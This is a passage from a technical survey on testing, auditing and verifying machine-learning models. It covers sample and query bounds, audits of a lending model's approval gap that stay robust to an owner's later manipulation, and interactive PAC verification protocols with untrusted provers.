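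Testing can also take far fewer samples than learning. One example is the class of ten-bit filters that output 1 on every string beginning with 1 and anything on the others. Its VC dimension is 512, because the 512 strings beginning with 0 can get any labels. To test membership, the overseer only has to look for a string that begins with 1 and gets output 0. At ε = 1%, 299 random samples are enough. For n-bit filters the VC dimension is 2^(n−1), but 299 samples are still enough.

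### Without chosen queries

The linearity test needs the output on x + y, and an overseer with only sample access will almost never draw that string. It needs on the order of n + 1/ε samples, a result that Arora and colleagues credit to Goldreich and Ron. If it draws noticeably fewer than n random strings, probably no string is a sum of others. Every pattern of outputs then fits some parity filter, so the overseer cannot tell a parity filter from a random function. Once it has about n samples, it can find the only parity filter that fits them and compare that filter with f on another 1/ε or so, which amounts to learning the function. Without chosen queries, the number of samples needed again grows with the VC dimension.

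In many applications nobody can choose the inputs freely. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, consider medical records labelled by whether the patient has a disease. A researcher cannot make up a patient and observe the label. They prove that testing for k-juntas from random samples takes on the order of

(1/ε) (√(2^k log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k))

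samples, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k bits out of n. The best method checks every set of k bits, and rules a set out when two samples agree on those bits but have different labels. Two samples that agree on k given bits tend to turn up after about √(2^k) draws, and the logarithms account for the number of sets to rule out. For ten relevant bits out of 300, the formula without its constant factor gives about 250/ε samples. The corresponding formula for learning the function gives about 1,070/ε, and the one for adaptive queries gives 23 + 10/ε.

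*Active testing* is a compromise between samples and queries. The overseer draws many unlabelled inputs but asks for the function's output on only a few of them. *Active Property Testing* shows that testing for unions of k intervals on a line this way requires on the order of 1/ε⁴ outputs, however large k is. The test uses the fact that a union of few intervals rarely gives different labels to two points very close together. If the overseer must get the output on every input it draws, it needs on the order of √k samples under the uniform distribution, because it takes about that many draws to get two points close enough to compare.

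### When the distribution is unknown

If the overseer knows the input distribution, whatever that distribution is, it can test for unions of k intervals with on the order of √k samples. *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms, 2020) proves that an overseer that does not know the distribution needs at least on the order of k/log k samples, nearly as many as learning takes. This bound also applies to active testing, where the overseer may need only a few outputs but must still draw nearly k inputs to learn enough about their distribution.

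The proof uses the *lower VC dimension* of a class on a set of inputs, which is the largest d for which the class shatters *every* choice of d inputs from the set. The ordinary VC dimension only requires the class to shatter *some* choice of d inputs. For unions of k intervals, both equal 2k on any set of at least 2k points on a line, because the class shatters any 2k of them.

Suppose the two dimensions both equal d on some set of at least 5d inputs. An opponent secretly picks a subset of these inputs, lets only that subset occur, and labels each input in it by a coin toss. If the subset has at most d inputs, some function in the class fits all the labels, so the overseer must accept. If the subset is several times larger than d, the class can produce only a tiny share of the possible labellings, so the random labels are almost certainly far from all of them and the overseer must reject.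 Because the labels are random in both cases, the overseer can only distinguish the cases by how many different inputs can occur. Earlier results on estimating how many values a distribution can take show that this requires on the order of d/log d samples. The argument does not apply to an overseer who knows the distribution, since they already know how many inputs can occur.

The result also does not apply to the class of filters that must flag every string beginning with 1. No filter in the class can label such a string 0, so the lower VC dimension is zero on any set that contains one. On the strings beginning with 0, the two dimensions are equal, but the class shatters the whole set, so there are no larger subsets on which random labels would be far from the class.

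Blais and colleagues apply the bound to several other classes, including *halfspaces*, which output 1 when a weighted sum of the features exceeds a threshold. The linear lending model is a halfspace. If the features have a Gaussian distribution, an overseer can test whether a model on n features is a halfspace with a constant number of chosen queries or order √n random samples. If the distribution is unknown, testing with random samples alone requires at least order n/log n samples.

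The table gives the orders of magnitude for a fixed ε, leaving out constant factors.

| Class tested | VC dimension | Chosen queries, known distribution | Random samples, known distribution | Random samples, unknown distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity filters on n bits | n | constant | n (uniform) | n |
| k-juntas on n bits | 2^k + log C(n, k) | k log k (uniform) | √(2^k log C(n, k)) + log C(n, k) (uniform) | the same |
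| Unions of k intervals | 2k | constant | √k | at least k/log k |
| Halfspaces on n features | n + 1 | constant (Gaussian) | √n (Gaussian) | at least n/log n |

A tester can make up for not knowing the distribution by choosing its own queries, provided it can base each query on earlier answers. *Distribution-free Junta Testing* (2018) gives such an adaptive tester for k-juntas that makes about k²/ε queries under any distribution, and later work reduced this to order k log k for a fixed ε. A tester that fixes its queries in advance needs at least order 2^(k/3) queries.

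### How rich the overseer's own tests can be

An average claim holds only for the distribution it is stated for, so an overseer may want to check that the inputs in use still come from that distribution. The usual measure of the difference between two distributions is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. Each set corresponds to a *distinguisher*, a yes-or-no function that outputs 1 on inputs in the set and 0 otherwise. The total variation distance is therefore the largest difference that any possible distinguisher could detect.

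Testing against all distinguishers requires many samples. Checking that n-bit strings are uniformly distributed takes on the order of 2^(n/2) samples, which is about 32 for ten bits and about 10^45 for 300.

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) limits the distinguishers to a class F. The overseer must accept if the unknown distribution equals the reference distribution, and reject if the average output of some function in F differs between the two by more than ε. If F has VC dimension d, on the order of d/ε² samples are enough. The overseer compares each function's average output on the sample with its average under the reference distribution, and rejects if they differ by more than ε/2 for any function. Uniform convergence ensures that the sample averages are accurate for all functions in F simultaneously.

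Bun and colleagues suggest applying the test, for example, to the records of patients with a disease. If the recorded features are uniformly distributed in the general population, the test can show whether some small decision tree picks out a group that is overrepresented among the patients. A polynomial number of samples is enough even when testing against all circuits of a fixed polynomial size. This bound doesn't cover computing time, and trying every circuit would take far too long.

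A smaller class of distinguishers also misses more differences between distributions. Suppose a distribution produces only ten-bit strings with an even number of 1s, each equally likely. Its total variation distance from the uniform distribution on all ten-bit strings is 1/2, but any nine of its bits are uniformly random. No distinguisher that reads at most nine bits can detect the difference, while the parity filter on all ten bits detects it easily.

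The overseer should therefore choose F to suit the claims it wants to carry over. If F includes the function that outputs 1 wherever a model fails, a passed test means the failure rate in use is probably within ε of the rate under the reference distribution. For the self-driving car that always fails in snow, a distinguisher that outputs 1 on snowy trips would reveal a move to a snowy region. However, a test with ε = 1% cannot establish a failure rate of 0.03%, and reducing ε to 0.01% multiplies the number of samples needed by 10,000. Bun and colleagues also use such tests to help a verifier check an untrusted prover's claims about a distribution.

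Rademacher complexity bounds the number of samples the overseer needs for a particular reference distribution. Let R_m be the Rademacher complexity of F, averaged over samples of m points from that distribution. If R_m is at most ε/16, then m samples plus on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² more are enough. If R_m is above 4ε and m is at least a constant times 1/ε², the overseer needs at least on the order of √m samples.

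The lower bound uses the birthday problem. We draw m points from the reference distribution and toss a coin for each to split them into two groups. When the Rademacher complexity is high, some function in F probably matches the coin tosses well enough that its averages on the two groups differ by more than 2ε. Its average on at least one group then differs by more than ε from its average under the reference distribution. The overseer must reject if its samples come only from that group.

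With far fewer than √m draws, however, the overseer is unlikely to draw the same point twice, by the birthday paradox. Without a repeat, the draws look exactly like fresh draws from the reference distribution, a distribution the overseer must accept. For the class of all functions on n bits, the Rademacher complexity stays high until m is around 2^n, so the argument gives the 2^(n/2) samples needed to test uniformity.

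The upper bound is of order m and the lower bound is of order √m, and this gap reflects real differences between classes. Testing a distribution against unions of k intervals takes only order √k samples, although learning such a union takes order k. For other classes with a VC dimension of about d, a test that works with every reference distribution needs order d samples, nearly as many as uniform convergence requires.

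## Auditing a model that its owner may change afterwards

With random sampling, an auditor needs few queries to estimate the gap between a lending model's approval rates for two groups, but the estimate applies only to the model the auditor queried. Owners update their models for innocent reasons, and an owner could also show the auditor a fair model and later deploy a more profitable one. Yan and Zhang, who cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a precedent for gaming a test, study what an auditor can still guarantee when the model may change after the audit.

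### The game and the version space

The auditor knows the class H that the model comes from and the distribution of applicants. It queries the model on a set S of inputs, and may use earlier answers to choose later inputs. It then estimates the *approval gap* μ, the approval rate in one group minus the rate in the other. After the audit, the owner may switch to any model in H that gives the same answers on S, since the auditor could expose any other model by repeating its queries. The models that give these answers, including the original, form the *version space*.

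The *μ-diameter* of the version space is the difference between the largest and smallest gap among its models, which is the most the owner can change the gap by switching between them. If the diameter is at most 2ε, the midpoint between the largest and smallest gap is within ε of the gap of every model the owner could switch to. Yan and Zhang call an audit with this guarantee *manipulation-proof*.

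Suppose ten applicants have credit scores from 1 to 10. Group A has scores 6 to 10 and group B has scores 1 to 5. The auditor queries 6, 8 and 10 in group A and 1, 3 and 5 in group B, and the model approves only 8 and 10. If the class contains all functions, the owner can still choose any decisions for the other four applicants without changing these six answers. The approval rate can then be anywhere from 2/5 to 4/5 in group A and from 0 to 2/5 in group B, so the six answers are consistent with any gap from 0, where the groups have equal approval rates, to 0.8.

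If the class instead contains only cut-off models, which approve everyone at or above some score, the cut-off must be 7 or 8, so the gap is 0.8 or 0.6 and the diameter falls to 0.2. The choice of queries also matters for this class. If the auditor had queried 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 10 and found only the last three approved, the cut-off could be anything from 4 to 8, and the gap could still move by 0.4.

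### The number of queries

Yan and Zhang define the cost of a manipulation-proof audit recursively. For a version space V, let V[x, y] be the models in V that answer y on input x. Then

Cost(V) = 0 if the μ-diameter of V is at most 2ε, and otherwise

Cost(V) = 1 + min over x of max over y of Cost(V[x, y]).

At each step the auditor picks the input that will leave it needing the fewest further queries if it gets the least helpful answer. No deterministic auditor can guarantee an error of at most ε with fewer than Cost(H) queries. For the ten applicants and ε = 0.1, Cost(H) is nine if the class contains all functions and three if it contains only cut-offs.

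In general, Cost(H) is at most of order ln|H|/ε². By uniform convergence, some set of that many inputs gives an accurate estimate of the gap for every model in the class. Two models that agree on this set have the same estimated gap, so their true gaps are nearly equal. The factor ln|H| appears because the set must work for every model the owner could switch to. For the class of all functions on N inputs, ln|H| is about 0.69N, and the bound is worse than querying every input.

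The auditor can also learn the model. If every model in the version space disagrees with the original on at most a fraction α of applicants, the gap can move by at most α/p, where p is the smaller group's share of applicants. When that share is 10%, disagreement on 1% of applicants can shift the gap by ten percentage points. Learning can still take few queries when the class is small. For linear models with d features and no constant term, adaptive learning to error ε takes on the order of d log(1/ε) queries under well-behaved distributions. When d is small and ε is tiny, that is far fewer than the 1/ε² queries of a random sample, which would not protect against a switch.

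Finding the best queries is hard. Under a standard complexity assumption, no efficient algorithm can approximate Cost(H) to within a factor of 0.3 ln|H|. Yan and Zhang therefore give a practical algorithm that starts from a guess at the model. It selects inputs so that any two models that match the guess on all of them have gaps within 2ε of each other. If the real model also matches the guess on these inputs, the audit ends; otherwise, the algorithm uses the mismatch to improve the guess. With a suitable learner, the number of queries exceeds Cost(H) only by logarithmic factors in the number of models and inputs.

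Their VC-dimension lower bound applies to the easier task of estimating the gap of a fixed model. It holds for any class with VC dimension d of at least 1,600 and any ε up to 1/40. If the auditor makes at most on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries, the estimate will be off by more than ε with probability above 1/8 for some distribution and some model in the class. Random sampling is therefore close to optimal for a fixed model when d is much larger than 1/ε².

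A manipulation-proof estimate must also be right about the present model, so the same lower bound applies, but it can require far more queries. Suppose the class shatters d inputs, half in each group, and these are the only inputs that occur or that the auditor can query. Each answer then gives no information about the other inputs, and the auditor needs at least (1 − ε)d queries to reduce the diameter to 2ε. For a million inputs and ε = 0.01, that is 990,000 queries, compared with about 73,800 for a fixed model at 95% confidence.

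### When the class can fit any answers

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, prove that if the class contains all functions, the μ-diameter after any audit is exactly

2 − (share of group A queried + share of group B queried).

With three of five applicants queried in each group, this gives 2 − 6/5 = 0.8, as in the example. The owner reaches one extreme by approving every unqueried member of group A and rejecting every unqueried member of group B, and the other by doing the opposite. The result does not depend on the answers or on which applicants within a group are queried. No strategy, adaptive or not, can therefore beat drawing the same number of applicants from each group at random. An auditor who does not know the class is in the same position, because they must allow for all functions.

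Real models may not fit every labelling of every input. Godinot and colleagues extend the result to classes that can match any answers on the audit set S and still predict group membership on the remaining inputs with a small error rate η. The owner needs both abilities because the gap is most extreme when the model keeps its audited answers on S and approves only one group elsewhere. If the groups are of equal size, the owner can still move the gap over at least a fraction 1 − 2η of the range available with all functions. With 60% of each group queried and η = 5%, that range is at least 0.72, compared with 0.8 for all functions, so a cleverly chosen audit set can improve on a random one by at most a tenth.

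Godinot and colleagues also analyse *dictionary* models, which store labels for m inputs and output 0 on all others. The class has VC dimension m and ranges from very simple to unrestricted as m grows. Suppose an auditor queries 50 applicants in each of two groups of 500, and every answer is 0. The gap can then move by 0.04 if m is 10 and by 0.4 if m is 100. Once m reaches 450, it can move by 1.8, as much as for the class of all functions.

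With m = 1, the dictionaries are the single-point filters and the all-zero filter, the same class for which universal claims took so many queries to certify. But a single approval changes the gap by only 0.002, so an auditor who can tolerate that error can certify the gap without any queries.

The μ-diameter counts movement in both directions. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far an owner with an unrestricted class can widen the gap, even if the auditor chooses the best possible inputs to query. Let N be the number of rejections in the favoured group plus the number of approvals in the other, which are the decisions the owner would flip to widen the gap. After B queries, the owner can still widen it by at least (N − B)/s, where s is the size of the larger group.

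For example, take two groups of 500 with approval rates of 60% and 40%. N is then 400, made up of the 200 rejected members of the favoured group and the 200 approved members of the other. If the auditor uses all 100 queries on these applicants, the owner can still widen the gap from 0.2 to 0.8. A random sample of 100 would include only about 40 of them and allow a gap of about 0.92. However, the targeted sample gives a badly wrong estimate of the present gap, because everyone in it from the favoured group was rejected and everyone from the other group was approved. An auditor who must also estimate that gap accurately has to query some other applicants too, which lets the owner widen the gap further.

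### Capacity and manipulability in trained models

Godinot and colleagues tested how these results carry over to linear models, perceptrons, decision trees and gradient-boosted trees. They used 500 combinations of training settings and treated each as a separate class. The data were 395 student records, 6,172 records from COMPAS (a dataset for predicting reoffending) and 22,268 income records. They measured each class's *manipulability* as its average μ-diameter after random audits of 10% of the records, and its *capacity* as its Rademacher complexity averaged over samples of several sizes.

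Manipulability rose with capacity on all three datasets. On the student and income data, tree-based models reached the maximum capacity of 1, and the most manipulable classes came close to the largest possible diameter. On COMPAS, no class had a capacity above 0.2, and the effect was weaker. Linear models and perceptrons left the owner little room for manipulation on the two larger datasets, but they too could fit the small student dataset well enough to become harder to audit.

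On COMPAS and the income data, the settings that predicted best on new records had manipulability near zero, so an honest owner would usually choose a model that is easy to audit. A dishonest owner could choose the most manipulable setting instead and lose less than 1% in accuracy, except with trees and linear models on the student data. This loss is the difference in accuracy between the most accurate models under each setting. A model that pushes the gap to its extreme must decide largely by group membership and could be much less accurate, so the μ-diameter may overstate what a profit-seeking owner would do.

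Verma and colleagues also found that trained models moved less than the bound for an unrestricted owner allows. On COMPAS, about 50 queries left the owner of a logistic regression very little room to change the model afterwards.

### Vouching for the replacements

The version space excludes models that have the same approval gap but answer some audit queries differently. Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu (2024) criticise the definition for this in *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models*, because such a model would be an acceptable replacement.

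In *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026), the owner declares a class F of models it may switch to, which need not contain the old model. The auditor sees the old model's decisions on random applicants. In *weak auditing*, the auditor must output one model from F whose gap is within ε of the old model's, or as close as F allows. In *strong auditing*, it must identify all such models, so that the owner can choose any of them. For a finite F, on the order of log|F|/ε² samples are enough for either task.

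For infinite classes, Ajarra and Basu introduce the *SP dimension*, named after statistical parity, which means equal approval rates. It resembles the VC dimension but counts labellings as the same if they discriminate between the groups in the same way, so it is never larger than the VC dimension. They state that weak auditing takes on the order of SP dimension/ε² samples, up to logarithmic factors. They also state that a class with infinite VC dimension has infinite SP dimension and is neither weakly nor strongly auditable.

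On the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate the gap of a fixed model from any class. Ajarra and colleagues achieve that rate without knowing the class, by estimating the model's largest parity coefficients, the same kind of quantity as c_S in the linearity test. A strong auditor has a harder task because it must judge the gap of every model in F and knows the distribution of applicants only from the sample. This requires uniform convergence over F, which fails when the VC dimension is infinite. An auditor that knew the distribution, as in Yan and Zhang's game, could calculate the gap of each replacement directly and would only have to estimate the gap of the old model.

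The impossibility result for weak auditing is doubtful. Suppose F contains all functions and each applicant is rare. If the old gap is about 0.2, the auditor can match it by outputting a model that approves a randomly chosen fifth of one group and nobody in the other. The proof equates the difference between two models' gaps with the number of pairs of applicants they treat differently, but those differences can cancel out in the gap.

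In their experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a logistic regression with neural networks or random forests. They drew a finite set of candidates from each class, so they did not test the infinite case. In one experiment, 7.5% of the candidates preserved the gap, and the auditor identified them from 200 samples.

### Consistency, a known class and committed weights

Yan and Zhang's game assumes that the owner answers the auditor with the real outputs of a model in H and keeps to those answers afterwards. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) considers an owner who alters the answers sent to the auditor, and finds that a few changes may be enough to pass. For example, if the auditor queries 100 members of each group and the true gap between these samples is 0.25, the owner has to change only five of the 200 answers to meet a limit of 0.20.

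Repeating the queries exposes the change only if they reach the model that serves ordinary users. Even then, an owner with a high-capacity model can avoid detection by training the model to give those five answers and behave differently on other queries. Godinot and colleagues point out that such an owner does not have to lie to pass the audit.

The auditor usually knows the class only because the owner has declared it, and the guarantee does not hold if that declaration is false. In the example with ten applicants, an auditor who wrongly believes that the model is a cut-off would report that the gap is between 0.6 and 0.8, when it could be as low as 0. A property test can check that the present model is close to the declared class, but not that a later replacement will be.

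Other knowledge may help the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies one kind. According to Verma and colleagues' summary, an auditor's prior knowledge can limit manipulation under certain conditions if the auditor keeps it private, but an audit based on public knowledge remains vulnerable.

If the owner makes a binding commitment to the model's weights before seeing any queries, the version space contains a single model and its μ-diameter is zero. The random sample needed to estimate the gap is then the same size for every function class. An owner who commits only after seeing the queries could first fit a model to them. The auditor also needs evidence that the deployed system runs the committed weights, which cryptographic proofs can provide. Godinot and colleagues recommend a related remedy, in which owners supply certificates that may be hard to produce but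 are easy to check. They cite a certificate of fair training for decision trees, and also argue that regulators should have more than black-box access.

The auditor would need a new commitment and a new sample after each update. A commitment also does little to help verify universal claims, because the adversary argument applies even to a fixed model that the auditor can only query.

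## Checking that a learned model is close to the best in its class

A commitment to the weights shows which model the owner runs, but not whether the owner could have supplied a better one. *Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a company that offers a trained classifier for $1,000,000 and reports 80% accuracy on a validation set. The buyer can check the 80% on a random sample, but also needs to know how close the model is to the best in its class to judge whether it is worth the price.

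### PAC verification

Goldwasser and colleagues introduced *PAC verification* to formalize this problem. The verifier and the prover each draw labelled examples from the same unknown distribution, and they may exchange messages. At the end the verifier either rejects or outputs a function h, usually the one the prover proposed. Let H be the class of functions that h has to compete with, and let opt be the lowest error of any function in H. The protocol must meet two conditions, whatever the distribution:

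- Completeness: with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a function with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- Soundness: with any prover, however dishonest or powerful, the verifier outputs a function with error above opt + ε with probability at most δ.

As with proper learning, a proper protocol only ever outputs functions from H.

The buyer might instead ask for a cryptographic proof that the seller ran the promised training program. Such a proof shows only that the program ran correctly on a fixed input, which could be skewed or mislabelled data. Even with good data, training can produce a poor model, for example when a neural network gets stuck at weights that no small change improves. Under PAC verification, the verifier must reject a poor model even if the seller did everything as promised, and it can accept a good model without knowing how the seller found it.

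### When some function is nearly perfect

In the realizable case, where some function in H makes no errors, the buyer knows that opt is zero and only has to estimate the error of h. Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier draw a sample and accept if h is wrong on at most 0.9ε of it. By Hoeffding's inequality, on the order of 1/ε² examples are enough to give the test at least a 90% chance of accepting any h with error at most 0.8ε, and at least a 90% chance of rejecting any h with error above ε. For ε = 0.1 this takes about 11,500 examples, whatever the VC dimension. Learning a class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of d/ε examples, so the number of examples saved grows without limit as d increases. The same test works whenever opt is at most ε/2.

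In the agnostic case, opt can take any value. Anyone who knows a function in H that is better than the seller's can prove it exists by naming it, since the buyer can estimate its error from a small sample. The seller has to prove that no such function exists, which is a claim about every member of H.

### A certificate of loss

For some classes, a short message can prove that every function in the class has a high error. Goldwasser and colleagues call this message a *certificate of loss*. Their simplest example is the class of cut-offs on a line.

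Suppose applicants have credit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and the correct label is 1 if the applicant repays. Among applicants scoring below 50, 20% repay, compared with 80% of those scoring 50 or more. The best cut-off is 50. It wrongly rejects the 10% of all applicants who score below 50 and repay, and wrongly approves the 10% who score 50 or more and default, so its error is 20%.

The certificate consists of two scores a and b, with a no larger than b. Let A be the applicants who score below a and repay, and B the applicants who score at least b and default. A cut-off at or below b approves everyone in B, and a cut-off above b rejects everyone in A. Every cut-off is therefore wrong about all of A or all of B, so its error is at least the smaller of the two groups' shares of all applicants. With a = b = 50, both shares are 10%, so no cut-off has an error below 10%.

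The verifier checks the certificate by estimating the shares of A and B from its own sample. It must keep this sample secret from the prover until the prover has sent its message. About 24,000 examples are enough to estimate both shares and the error of the proposed cut-off to within 0.01 each, at 95% confidence.

The certificate proves only that the minimum error is at least 10%, when it is actually 20%, because the best cut-off is wrong about both groups and the argument counts only one of them. This method therefore shows that the seller's error is at most about twice the minimum. That still rules out bad offers. For example, a cut-off of 30 has an error of 32%, so the seller would need a certificate that the minimum is at least 16%. A contains at least 16% of applicants only if a is at least 57.5, and B does only if b is at most 42.5. Since a may not exceed b, no such certificate exists.

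An honest prover can always certify half of opt, even if the best cut-off t makes more errors on one side than the other. Suppose that 15% of applicants score below t and repay, while 5% score at least t and default. The prover moves a down from t until A contains only 10% of applicants, which is half of opt. The 5% removed from A score between a and t and repay. At least another 5% must score in that range and default, since otherwise a would be a better cut-off than t. The prover can therefore move b down from t, without going below a, until B also contains 10%.

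### Checking many certificates at once

The class of single cut-offs has VC dimension 1, so learning it takes about as few examples as checking the certificate. To construct a class that takes fewer examples to check than to learn, Goldwasser and colleagues divide the line into d segments and allow each function a separate cut-off in every segment, much as a lender might set a separate cut-off for each of d regions. This class has VC dimension d, so learning it takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

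For each segment, the prover now sends a pair of scores and the share of all applicants that it claims are in each of the segment's two groups. The claimed shares of one group per segment add up to a lower bound on the error of every function in the class. If there are a million segments and the total is 10%, a typical share is one in ten million, so it is impractical for the verifier to estimate each one.

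Instead, the verifier checks all the claims together. The groups divide the applicants into 2d + 1 cells, with two per segment and one for everybody else. The prover's message specifies a probability for every cell. The verifier sorts its sample into these cells and runs an *identity test*, which accepts if the actual distribution matches the specified one and rejects if the two are far apart in total variation distance. Such tests count how often two samples fall into the same cell, and repeats start to appear after about √d draws. The test only needs to detect whether the claims are far off in total, not which ones are false. The verifier therefore needs on the order of √d examples for a fixed ε, up to a logarithmic factor.

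The factor of 2 in the guarantee does not explain the saving. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, without a prover, learning a function with error at most 2 × opt + ε still takes at least on the order of d/log d examples. The same lower bound applies to deciding whether opt is low or high without a prover.

*PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (Mutreja and Shafer, 2023) removes the factor of 2 with a protocol that also covers unions of d intervals. The prover divides the line into d/ε pieces of equal probability and reports how common each label is in each piece. A union of d intervals has at most 2d endpoints, so it cuts through at most 2d pieces, which have total probability at most 2ε. On each remaining piece, the union gives a single output, so the reported frequencies determine its error there. Once an identity test has confirmed the report, the verifier can use the report to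 find a nearly optimal union without further examples. The whole protocol uses on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples.

In 2026, Bun and colleagues reduced this to √d/ε² by testing the reported distribution only against distinguishers built from the class itself. They also give a protocol for unions of k disjoint rectangular boxes in n dimensions. For fixed ε and n, it uses on the order of k^(6/7) logⁿ k examples, which is fewer than learning requires when k is large enough. Ignoring constants, the logarithmic factor in two dimensions still outweighs the saving at k = 1,000,000.

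### The square-root lower bound

No protocol can use many fewer examples than these. Mutreja and Shafer prove that for every class of VC dimension d, a verifier that must work for all distributions needs at least on the order of √d/ε² examples. If the VC dimension is infinite, no finite number is enough.

The proof takes d equally likely inputs that the class shatters and considers two ways of labelling them. With *coin-toss* labels, a fresh fair coin decides the label at every draw, so every function has error 1/2. With *biased* labels, each input has a hidden, more likely label, which it receives with probability 1/2 + ε. Because the class shatters the inputs, some function in it outputs the more likely label on all d inputs and has error 1/2 − ε.

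Anyone with a PAC verifier of accuracy ε/2 can tell these cases apart without a prover. They simulate the honest prover as it would behave if the labels were coin tosses, which they can do because they know that distribution completely. If the labels are coin tosses, the verifier probably outputs a function with error 1/2. If the labels are biased, soundness ensures that the verifier probably rejects or outputs a function with error at most 1/2 − ε/2. If it outputs a function, they can tell which error the function has using on the order of 1/ε² further examples.

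Distinguishing the cases takes many examples because only repeated inputs help. An input's more likely label is random, so a single label for that input gives no information about which case holds. Two labels for the same input agree with probability 1/2 if they are coin tosses and 1/2 + 2ε² if they are biased. Detecting this difference takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ pairs, and m examples contain about m²/(2d) pairs, so m must be at least on the order of √d/ε². This is a rough version of a bound that Liam Paninski proved in 2008 and that Mutreja and Shafer rely on.

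*Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (Caro, Eisert and colleagues, 2024) shows that an untrusted prover does not help the verifier in many other settings, as long as they exchange only non-quantum messages. If the task is to distinguish one completely specified case from many alternatives, the verifier can work out for itself what an honest prover would send in the specified case, so a real prover saves it no samples or queries.

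Bun and colleagues prove a similar bound even for a verifier that has to accept honest provers only when the inputs follow one particular distribution. This bound uses Rademacher complexity in place of VC dimension. If the class has Rademacher complexity above 4ε on m inputs from that distribution, and m is at least a constant times 1/ε⁴, the verifier needs at least on the order of √m examples.

### A class where the prover hardly helps

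For some classes, √d examples are far too few. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class on a set of 2d² inputs. They choose its functions at random from those that output 1 on exactly half of the inputs, and they keep the class small enough that its VC dimension is at most on the order of d log d.

Suppose the correct label is always 1, and the verifier knows this. Each function is then wrong wherever it outputs 0, so the best function is the one that outputs 0 on the least likely set of inputs. The verifier therefore has to find out which inputs are likely.

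Suppose that only the inputs on which some function f outputs 1 can occur, all equally often, so f makes no errors. A dishonest prover sends the messages that an honest one would send if all 2d² inputs were equally likely. If the verifier draws far fewer than d examples, it probably sees no input twice, and its sample looks like one from the full set. It therefore accepts some function h. But the sample is also consistent with many other functions in the class, and any two functions in the class share at most three quarters of the inputs on which they output 1. No h can have low error for two such functions, so the accepted h probably has high error. Proper verification therefore takes at least on the order of d examples, and the prover's help reduces the number needed by at most a logarithmic factor in d.

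The difficulty arises because the prover must propose a function in the class. If it could instead propose the function that always outputs 1, the verifier could use on the order of 1/ε² examples to confirm that this function makes almost no errors. But a buyer might need a function from the class, for instance if its equipment can only run models of a certain form.

The table compares the results for d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

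| Task | Examples | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate one model's error | 1/ε² | 100 |
| Learn a function within ε of the best | d/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Verify, any class (lower bound) | √d/ε² | 100,000 |
| Verify unions of d intervals, Mutreja and Shafer | √d/ε^2.5 | 316,000 |
| Verify unions of d intervals, Bun and colleagues | √d/ε² | 100,000 |
| Verify d cut-offs to within a factor of 2, Goldwasser and colleagues | √d/ε⁶ | 1,000,000,000 |
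| Verify properly, the specially constructed class (lower bound) | d | 1,000,000 |

At this accuracy, the original protocol for d cut-offs would need ten times as many examples as learning. It would save examples only when d exceeds 100 million, although its designers expected a better identity test to reduce the 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε². The bound in the last row is for fixed ε and doesn't show how the number of examples grows as ε shrinks, so the apparent 100-fold saving over learning may not be real.

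Reducing the verifier's work also means more work for the prover. An identity test may reject a specification that is only roughly right, so an honest prover has to know the distribution very accurately. In Mutreja and Shafer's protocol, the honest prover uses on the order of d²/ε⁴ examples, or 10^16 here, although 10^8 would be enough to learn a good function. Bun and colleagues assume that the honest prover knows the distribution.

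### Random examples in place of queries

A prover may also have better access to the data than the verifier. In the *interactive Goldreich–Levin* protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues, the inputs are uniformly random n-bit strings and a fixed function f determines their labels. The prover can query f on any string, but the verifier sees only random examples. The class H consists of weighted sums of at most t parities, and it includes shallow decision trees. These sums can take values other than 0 and 1, so the error is the average squared difference between the sum and the label.

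As in the analysis of the linearity test, f is a weighted sum of parities with weights c_S, whose squares add up to 1, so at most 1/τ² weights have size τ or more. Once the verifier knows which parities have these large weights, it can estimate each weight from random examples and add up the weighted parities to get a function that is nearly as good as the best in H.

Finding those parities is the hard part, because there are 2^n candidates. Under a standard assumption about learning parities from noisy labels, no efficient algorithm can find them from random examples alone. With queries, the Goldreich-Levin algorithm (1989) finds them efficiently, so the prover could run it and send the verifier a list. The verifier would detect any listed parity with a small weight when estimating that weight. But it could not check all the unlisted parities for one with a large weight that the prover had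 left out.

The verifier therefore runs the Goldreich–Levin algorithm itself and asks the prover only for the values of f. One round has four steps:

1. The verifier takes about log₂(40n/τ⁴) random examples, secretly chooses a bit position, and flips that bit in every example.
2. It tells the prover which strings are sums of these altered strings. The prover must return the value of f on each sum with each single bit flipped in turn.
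3. Flipping the secret bit again restores the original examples, so they are among the queries. The verifier already has their labels and rejects if any answer disagrees.
4. If all the answers agree, the verifier uses the full set to list parities that may have large weights. For each candidate, it takes a majority vote at every bit position to decide whether the parity includes that bit.

The prover cannot tell which answers the verifier can check. If it falsifies more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for some bit position, the verifier catches it with probability at least τ/(4n) in that round. If it falsifies fewer, the majority votes still give the right result. Repeating the round on the order of n/τ times makes a dishonest prover unlikely to hide a large weight without being caught.

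For 300-bit strings, τ = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the verifier uses 27 examples in each of about 52,000 rounds, or 1.4 million in total. The prover answers about 2 × 10^15 queries, so the verifier doesn't need query access of its own, but it still needs the computing time to process all the answers.

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) gives a protocol in which the number of examples the verifier needs does not depend on n. The verifier divides the parities at random into groups, so that each group probably contains at most one large weight. It can estimate the largest weight in a group without knowing which parity has it, and then asks the prover to name that parity. If the prover leaves one out, the verifier finds a group with a large weight that no named parity accounts for.

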